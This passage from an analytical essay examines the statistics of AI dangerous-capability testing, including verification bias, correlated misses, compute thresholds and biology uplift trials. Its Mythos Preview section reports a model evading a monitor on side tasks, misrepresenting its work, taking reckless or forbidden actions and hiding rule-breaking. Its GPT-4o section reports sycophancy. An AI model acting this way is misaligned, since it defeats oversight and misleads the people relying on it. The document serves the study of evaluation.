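Real tests usually fall in between. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the general formula, which adds a covariance to the 4 percent. The covariance is how far the rate of joint misses exceeds the rate expected by chance. If the correlation between the two screening tests on dangerous versions is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. In that case, 12 percent of dangerous versions get past both tests, so the first layer's sensitivity is 88 percent.

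Fanshawe and colleagues show that assuming independent errors can overstate the benefit of a second test. They used records of patients who had taken the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive should have raised sensitivity to 99 percent. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90 percent, and the repeat added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and repeating one test is an extreme case.

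Two AI screening tests can easily come close to that extreme. If both consist of multiple-choice questions, both may miss a model whose strength is practical work. If testers run both with the same poor harness, both will underestimate the same model's abilities. Some of the correlation may be less worrying. Medical statisticians sometimes attribute joint misses to mild cases of a disease, which are hard for any test to find. Similarly, the models that several AI tests miss could mostly be ones that have barely crossed the capability threshold, but only if the tests measure the dangerous ability.

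A developer choosing a second screening test should therefore consider whether it misses the same dangerous models as the first, as well as how many it misses. In the example, adding a test with a sensitivity of only 60 percent but independent errors would raise the combined sensitivity from 80 to 92 percent. A second test with 80 percent sensitivity would add nothing if it missed the same models as the first.

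### Why developers can't count their own misses

After running the scheme with one screening test, the developer in the example has the results of 17 in-depth tests, about 7 of which found a dangerous version. Because the developer ran in-depth tests only on flagged versions, the screening test had flagged all 7, so its sensitivity calculated from these records is 100 percent. If a much worse screening test had flagged only 4 of the 10 dangerous versions, the developer would have found fewer of them, but the calculation would still give 100 percent.

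Statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when the result of the test under study determines who gets the more reliable test used to check it. The developer can see how many flagged versions turned out to be safe, but not how many dangerous versions the first test missed. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26 percent had verification bias that the researchers hadn't recognised.

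Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983 that researchers still use. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* with an invented cancer screening programme of 500 people. A scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 have a normal scan, but 40 of them also have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who have a biopsy, 50 of the 55 with cancer had an abnormal scan, an apparent sensitivity of 91 percent.

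The correction applies the cancer rate among people who had biopsies to everyone with the same scan result. If 50 of 75 biopsies found cancer after an abnormal scan, then about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans probably have it. If 5 of 40 biopsies found cancer after a normal scan, then about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans probably have it too. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of about 57 percent.

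This correction works only if some people with normal results have the better test, and if only the scan result influenced who got it. Even then, when the better test finds few misses, one more or one fewer can change the estimate a lot. If the biopsies after normal scans had found 2 cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 percent. It would have been 87 percent with 1 cancer and 100 percent with none. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because it had found no misses. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70 percent.

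An AI developer would have the same difficulty. Suppose it randomly audited 10 of the 83 unflagged versions in the example. About four times in five it would find nothing dangerous, and the corrected estimate of the screening test's sensitivity would be 100 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent. If it found one dangerous version, the estimate would be about 46 percent. Auditing would still be better than testing only flagged versions, which would give the developer no chance of discovering that the screening test misses some dangerous versions.

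The in-depth test can also miss dangerous versions, and in the example it passes 0.8 of them on average. Because there is no third layer, the developer would find out only if someone later used the model to do harm, or if the developer retested an old version with a better test.

### What can a few failed attempts show?

The calculations so far assume that a test always gives the same result for a given model. In practice a model may fail a task on one try and succeed on the next, so the result also depends on how many tries it gets. Suppose a model can carry out an attack once in 100 tries on average. The chance that it fails every try in a 20-try test is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. But the chance that it succeeds at least once in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent.

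Whether 1,000 tries is realistic depends on the attack. An attacker can check automatically whether a piece of code breaks into a program and run the model again if it doesn't, but someone who follows a model's laboratory instructions may need weeks to find out that the instructions were wrong.

The *rule of three* is a convenient shortcut for interpreting a clean record. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. The upper limit is the probability p at which n cases in a row without the event would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), and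 e^(−3) is about 0.05, so pn is about 3.

Testers therefore need about 300 failures in a row to conclude that a model succeeds less than once in 100 tries. The shortcut is slightly off for 20 failures in a row, where the exact upper limit is 14 percent. A model that succeeds once in seven tries could plausibly fail all 20. If a regulator wanted less than a 1 percent chance of any success in 1,000 tries, the success rate per try would have to be below about 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 tries without a success.

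Developers run far fewer attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how they report such results. In one Anthropic evaluation, the model had 30 attempts at each challenge. In a report on Google's Gemini, the model had between 5 and 30, depending on the challenge's difficulty, and a single success counted as a solution. If the attempts were independent, 30 failures would not rule out a success rate of almost 10 percent, and 5 failures would not rule out a rate of 45 percent. Some developers report 0 percent without giving the number of attempts, which makes this calculation impossible.

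A small clean test can still be strong evidence, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is at a given rate of harmful output and at half that rate. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times more likely at a rate of 0.5 percent than at 1 percent, so it strongly favours the lower rate. It is only about 1.3 times more likely at 0.05 percent than at 0.1 percent.

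Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, also shows that the number of tries matters less if each try separates dangerous models from safe ones well. If a red-teaming campaign elicited harmful behavior from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, one campaign that elicited none would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses in a test for harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. This is the best statistical argument for in-depth testing. The percentages are illustrative, however, and Kaur doesn't claim that any real campaign achieves them.

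Complete successes are rare on long tasks, so testers often divide a task into milestones and start the model at each one from a prepared position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what it means if the model fails every time. The answer depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. If the attacker has to start over, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress, as with a stolen password that still works, doubling the attempts on a task with four milestones multiplies a small risk by about 16.

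In one worked example, a model fails ten times at each of four milestones. These results imply, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the chance of completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts if every failure means starting again, but for only 10 if the attacker keeps all progress. Both figures assume that the model is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the prepared positions, which the test can't check.

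Researchers are trying to learn more from small samples than how many tests found nothing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk from a much larger number of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tried a similar method on 7,725 queries, using 30 percent of them to predict the risk from the rest, and the predictions were reliable. But both groups came from the same collection, which included 25 paraphrases of each original query, and malicious users may ask for things unlike anything in the test.

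*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem, the chance of encountering a type of failure that testers haven't seen. Its calculations use the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once. If that number is high, there are probably other types that haven't appeared yet. This method, too, assumes that the test cases resemble what the model will encounter in use.

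### How late might a developer notice?

A developer that misses one dangerous model may catch its successor, so it also matters how long a danger goes unnoticed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of this. They place AI systems on a scale of danger, from 0 to 10 in their examples. The true level rises over time, and evaluators can't observe it. Evaluators have tests for every level, and their estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Bova and colleagues assume there are no false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The estimate's *bias* is the average gap between it and the true level.

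The model represents test quality as a detection rate, k, the amount of detection the tests provide per unit of the danger scale. If k is constant and a system is a distance d past a danger threshold, the chance that every test between the threshold and the system's true level fails to detect anything is e^(−kd). At a rate of 0.5, a system 2 units past the threshold goes unnoticed 37 percent of the time. At a rate of 2, the figure is 2 percent. The bias settles at about 1/k, so the estimate of the system's danger level would be about 2 units too low at the first rate and about half a unit too low at the second.

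In the main simulations, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by 1 unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak set that has a quarter of the detection rate. They then suppose that evaluators have built few tests for dangers above level 6, so the detection rate there falls to 0.1 for both sets.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected, in time steps |
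|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Close to zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | About 40% | 1.27 |

The last delay looks shorter than the one for tests that are weak throughout, but it excludes the 40 percent of cases in which evaluators never notice the crossing. Weak tests do fairly well if they continue far enough beyond the threshold, because evaluators get more chances to notice it as the system becomes more dangerous. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where testing drops off, both sets of tests missed the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

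Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse, with very weak tests up to level 6 and better ones after that. If the later tests were strong, evaluators usually detected that the threshold had been crossed, but about one time step later than with strong tests throughout. Until then, they badly underestimated the danger. In another simulation, competition between developers cut spending on new tests. Early investment improved the estimates at first, but they fell far behind the actual danger just after the threshold. The researchers conclude that evaluators should divide their budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers.

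Their model has no screening layer. Adding one would lower the detection rate, because any tests skipped as a result couldn't detect anything. The model also assumes that failing the more severe tests doesn't predict whether a system will fail a milder one, which is generous because tests often miss for the same reason. If a set of tests shares a blind spot, the chance of a miss stops falling as the system becomes more dangerous, and the delay could be much longer than in the simulations.

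### What nobody has measured

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They looked at METR's tests on software and research tasks and Apollo Research's tests of whether models scheme against their users, but could not turn the results into detection rates.

The quantities in the 100-version example have the same problem. No developer appears to have published the sensitivity of a screening or in-depth test to dangerous models. Nobody seems to know what share of model versions are dangerous or how often two tests miss the same dangerous model. Developers can measure what a test costs, how many versions it flags and how often a model succeeds at a particular task. They can also check how often two tests agree, but tests that agree about a hundred harmless models may still differ on the few dangerous ones.

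Expert reviews give similar reasons for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour testers find is a lower limit on how badly a model might behave.

To measure sensitivity directly, researchers would need many models known from other evidence to be dangerous. If a screening test flagged 9 out of 10 such models, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 56 percent to almost 100 percent.

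## Why might the first layer never call for the second?

The calculations above assume that every model takes the screening test and that every worrying result leads to an in-depth one. In practice, the trigger for in-depth testing may depend on a quantity that no longer tracks capability, such as the computing power used in training. The rules may also not cover a model that only the developer's employees use, or one that seems to have changed too little since its last assessment to need another. And someone may notice a problem that the rules don't treat as a reason to test further.

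### Why regulators began with training compute

Regulators use training compute as a first filter because developers can measure it easily and it is broadly related to ability. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, trace the idea to *scaling laws*, the predictable relationship between a model's performance and its compute, data and parameters. The filter also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

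The number of models the filter catches depends heavily on where regulators set the limit. The EU chose 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos found that about 20 models exceeded the EU's limit at the end of 2024, while no known model exceeded the US limit.

Training compute is also an indirect measure of risk, which is what regulators care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a very imperfect one. California's governor raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed a bill that used the 10^26 figure. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

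### More capability from less training

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as for post-training. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, explains how this changed around September 2024. Researchers had found ways to use much more post-training, including reinforcement learning, to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that these methods give the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

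Epoch believes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than its predecessor. If OpenAI had followed that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The exact figures are uncertain, and Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

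GPT-5 may still have been covered by the EU's rules, because a model can use less compute than GPT-4.5 and still exceed 10^25 operations. Its lower compute is a bigger problem for triggers that compare a model's compute with that of an earlier one. A rule that required new tests after a fourfold increase in raw compute would not have applied to GPT-5 if GPT-4.5 was the baseline. Anthropic's old measure, effective compute, accounted for better training methods, but someone had to estimate the improvement. In Epoch's illustration, spending on training falls by a factor of nine while performance stays the same, so whether such a model triggered new tests would depend almost entirely on that estimate.

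Epoch expected the fall to be temporary. Developers had been increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, the largest models have not always been the best. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller rivals.

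Distilling a larger model into a smaller one can also cut training compute, by up to about tenfold according to Pistillo and Villalobos. A model that would take 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch might then take only 5 × 10^24, half the EU's limit. If the larger model was above the limit, regulators at least know about it. Pistillo and Villalobos are more concerned about cases in which both models are below it, because neither the AI Act nor the American order made clear whether the larger model's compute should count. They suggest that regulators allow for a tenfold reduction when applying the limit to such models.

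Fine-tuning presents a similar problem on a smaller scale. Pistillo and Villalobos found that it significantly improves a model's general performance, by about 2 percent, once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They propose counting it towards the American limit when it exceeds 15 percent. This seems reasonable for general ability but too lenient for narrow skills, which include many dangerous ones. One of their examples is Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned for mathematics using less than a tenth of the original compute, and they note that fine-tuning can make a large difference on narrow tasks.

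### Compute at run time

Users can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at run time can usually replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26, although only the second would exceed the EU's limit. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more run-time compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing legal thresholds places any obligation on run-time compute.

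These exchanges have limits because many methods reach a plateau, beyond which extra computing time no longer helps, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more compute might be unable to use most of it without a lot of further research. More compute alone therefore doesn't necessarily make an old model dangerous.

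*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives several reasons why adding a limit on run-time compute would be insufficient for advanced agents. Researchers know much less about how ability grows with run-time compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task and the model. Several parties can divide the work so that none uses much compute. An agent can also store its results for another agent to use later, and an agent that keeps learning may need less compute over time for the same reasoning.

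Ord suggests that regulators could instead keep the 10^26 limit for pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of run-time compute. A developer could check both conditions before release. But as reasoning models become standard, this would increasingly amount to lowering the limit for everyone, and many more harmless models would need assessment.

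### Is a rough filter good enough?

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that these thresholds are crude. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler describe using compute to identify the models that deserve attention, then using capability tests to sort those models by risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise treats compute as an initial filter, not as a substitute for capability thresholds. Even *Beyond Training*, which criticizes reliance on training compute, treats it as useful for identifying potentially capable models.

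This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold. Anyone defending compute as a first filter also has to show that the threshold is low enough or that models below it can come under scrutiny another way.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. They say a regulator could set the compute limit to cover only models beyond the frontier, as the United States did, or to include models at the frontier or just below it. The right level also changes with time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in leading models are likely to be widely available within a year, including in open models that run on a personal computer. A fixed limit could therefore catch the first model with a dangerous ability and miss many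 later models that have it.

In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the limit or change the limit itself, although it needs some reason to look at a model before designating it. An early draft of the California bill would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This would have caught smaller models as training methods improved, but developers would have needed benchmarks to find out whether the law covered their models. The final version used compute and cost instead.

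### When a model is only for employees

A trigger that depends on public release doesn't cover the period before release, when employees may already be using the model to write code and run experiments. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners because of its cybersecurity skills, shows how a developer might check a model earlier.

Anthropic had previously let employees use a new model version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. When early training results for Mythos Preview pointed to a large jump in ability, the company added a 24-hour test period before widespread internal use, according to its *System Card* (2026). During that period, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, where it could have taken actions on the company's systems.

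Specialists ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They looked for sandbagging, measured the model's ability to evade safeguards, and tried to persuade it to steal its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. They also replayed a week of real requests from employees. The model refused to help with the theft, and the team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals. But they found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes misrepresented its own work. The team recommended going ahead, and internal use began on 24 February.

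The check missed the most serious problems, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model at work. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless or forbidden actions while trying to complete a task.

Anthropic gives several reasons. The automated tests had trouble imitating very long working sessions, which were the situations of most concern. Restricting access to a small group made the check safer but exposed the model to fewer kinds of task. The short deadline encouraged testers to concentrate on blatant failures, and rare behavior takes many trials to find. For example, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide that they had in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 300,000 realistic interactions for a 95 percent chance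 of seeing this even once.

The check mainly tested whether the model would behave as Anthropic intended, and only partly tested for dangerous capabilities. But a quick capability test would face much the same difficulties, particularly if the danger appears only in long tasks. The check did identify some of the problems in a milder form, and Anthropic considers it worthwhile. The company intends to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests in the software its employees use.

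Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also discovered oversights elsewhere in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities, and it is not confident that it found them all. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company says that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes didn't pose significant safety risks with this model, but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones.

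Whether Anthropic published its risk analysis of Mythos on time is in dispute. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the policy then in force required the company to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of some internal uses. Anthropic published on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The post argues that Anthropic probably broke its rule, and that giving the model to a few outside customers may have required publication even sooner. This is one reader's interpretation, but it shows that when a company must publish can depend on what counts as a deployment. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the part of the policy that covers updates on individual models, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page.

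### Old models with new tools

A developer can also make a model more capable without training it further, by giving it better software or tools. Training compute stays the same, and there may be no new version of the model to trigger a check. The vetoed California bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included a copy of a covered model combined with other software. But this applied only to models that had already exceeded the bill's limits, so it would not have included a smaller model that became dangerous because of its tools.

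### Small updates that add up

Suppose a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities only after a "material" change, which it defines as a rise of at least 5 points on a general benchmark. The last fully assessed version scored 40. The developer then releases five updates that each add 4 points.

| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
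| Fully assessed version | 40 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Update 4 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Update 5 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never runs the tests, even though the model has improved by four times the limit. If it compares each version with the last fully assessed one, as Google does, it runs them at the second update. The second method works only if the developer keeps the old baseline. If it briefly checks update 1, decides that nothing important has changed and uses that version for later comparisons, small gains can again accumulate unnoticed.

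Changes can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a task requires two skills, and a model gets each right 20 percent of the time, independently of the other, so it completes the task 4 percent of the time. Improving either skill to 60 percent would raise this to 12 percent, a gain of 8 percentage points. Improving both would raise it to 36 percent, a gain of 32 points. If the developer set its limit at 10 points and tested the two improvements separately, it would approve both, and it would discover the problem only by testing the combined model.

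Something similar happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it combined several changes in an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. The changes in this update, which included better use of feedback and memory, had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, encouraging their anger or urging impulsive actions. OpenAI evaluated the combined model but launched it anyway.

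### The GPT-4o update

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests also seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy and were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, though its researchers had discussed the risk and were studying related problems.

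OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached many people within a few days.

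The A/B tests with users were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the model, and it judged the tests by the same kind of ratings. Training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that people liked, which was also what the tests measured. The expert testers were a more independent check because they compared the model with what OpenAI wanted it to be.

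OpenAI says the launch was the wrong decision. It doesn't report how often testers have felt similar unease about models that turned out to be fine, so the warning may look clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, cancelling whenever they do would stop most launches. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update on the basis of subjective impressions alone. A layered scheme would have given it another option, which was to delay the launch for a day or two and run targeted tests on what was bothering the testers. That would have been much less disruptive than a rollback.

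Sycophancy is a behavioral problem, not a dangerous capability in the sense used here, so OpenAI's rules for severe risks would not have caught it. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. This usefully corrects the idea that a modest update needs only modest testing, but a developer that took it literally would have to test every update in full.

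Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw early signs of trouble weeks before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident but did not raise the alarm. It also reports that the company later acknowledged that some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

### When a developer doesn't follow its own rules

A trigger can also fail because the developer doesn't apply it as written. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and reported four lapses. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety buffer its policy required, a sixfold increase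 in scale. It had also replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy without first updating the policy.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three-day delay, which gave its staff time to improve the tests. Anthropic also considered the new autonomy tasks better than the old ones. The other two lapses, weak elicitation and an untested buffer, could have kept a trigger from working. Anthropic said it had no way to predict the buffer confidently, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. It thought this was acceptable while models were improving fairly smoothly, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

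Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed testing. It noted in the new policy that it couldn't predict the buffer precisely. It also began tracking gaps in its elicitation. A longer interval probably improves the tests, but it also gives a model more time to improve between them.

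## Do cheap tests measure the capability that matters?

Even if a trigger works exactly as written and the developer runs the screening test on every new version, the outcome depends on the proxy the test uses, such as virology questions or short hacking puzzles.

A proxy that leaves out a hard part of the real task can cause a false alarm, because a harmless model may score well on it. A proxy can also miss a dangerous model if it demands something that the real task doesn't. For example, a model might fail questions about obscure viral proteins but still be able to explain from a photograph why a beginner's cells are dying.

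A screening test can overstate every model's ability and still be useful, provided that the models that fail it really are harmless. But even a test that ranks nearly all models correctly can be a bad screen if the few exceptions are dangerous models with low scores. Researchers need to compare the test with a harder measure to find out whether it misses dangerous models.

### Biology at a computer

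Leading models do very well on biology questions. By 2025, the best model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems with experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, examined whether novices could use this ability and found that AI help made them about four times as accurate.

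The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight sets of biology tests. Participants had either ordinary internet resources alone or those resources plus access to several leading models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding or design task each, with up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

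The figure of about four is an odds ratio: with models, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while experts working without AI scored 22.2 percent.

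However, models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices who could consult models scored 25.3 percent. A model's score on a question set therefore overstated how much it helped these novices, even on the same questions. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

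In one long virology task, participants scored no better with models (53.4 percent) than without them (58.2 percent). The researchers suspect that models help most with finding the right literature, which participants didn't need to do because everyone had received the main scientific paper on the subject. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

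### Biology in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison in a real laboratory, the 153-participant trial that CSIS mentions. Between June and August 2025, novices, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

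The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They received a goal for each task and had to work out the method themselves, choosing materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

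The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few completions, a difference of one person means very little.

In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a small harm, no effect, or more than a doubling. They put the probability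 of some benefit at about 86 percent. They added the pooled analysis, which wasn't in their original plan, because low completion rates had weakened the planned comparisons.

Both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain why they helped so much more at a computer than at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Forty percent of the group with models never uploaded an image to one.

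The models caused some of the failures. In the DNA assembly task, they often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, even though the researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA.

Experts also misjudged which tasks would be hard. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete the core sequence. They expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. DNA assembly and virus production were much harder than expected. A developer who had asked the same experts what would most hinder novices might have built a screening test around the wrong step.

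### Could the trial have missed a dangerous model?

Researchers usually judge the cheap test against an expensive uplift trial, but the trial can also miss real uplift. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial like this one would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 percent. These percentages are the second factor in the formula for a two-layer scheme, so even a perfect screening test followed by this trial would, nearly two-thirds of the time, miss a model that doubled the odds.

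In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should design uplift trials to avoid missing a dangerous model, because that mistake is worse than a false alarm. They recommend enough participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement. If a trial finds no significant difference, they want researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits chosen in advance. A small trial can find no significant difference even when the model helps.

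The laboratory trial is fairly reassuring about a typical task, since the upper end of its interval is 2.62, below the fivefold threshold. But a ratio can't rise very far on a task that many people can already do. In the internet group, 55 percent could grow cells, so even perfect help could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8, and a fivefold threshold would never flag a model for that kind of help.

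### What the two studies show about newer models

The trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models its participants used, and developers have released several generations of models since mid-2025. GPT-5 reached participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and novices are getting better at using AI. If a better model stopped suggesting wrong DNA sequences but novices remained just as clumsy, success at DNA assembly could rise sharply while success at other tasks hardly changed.

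The computer-based study's results probably apply better to newer models, because those models are unlikely to know less biology. But developers may have tightened safeguards since the study, in which nearly 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with them. The study also can't show whether a newer model's advice would work in a laboratory, because its participants did no laboratory work.

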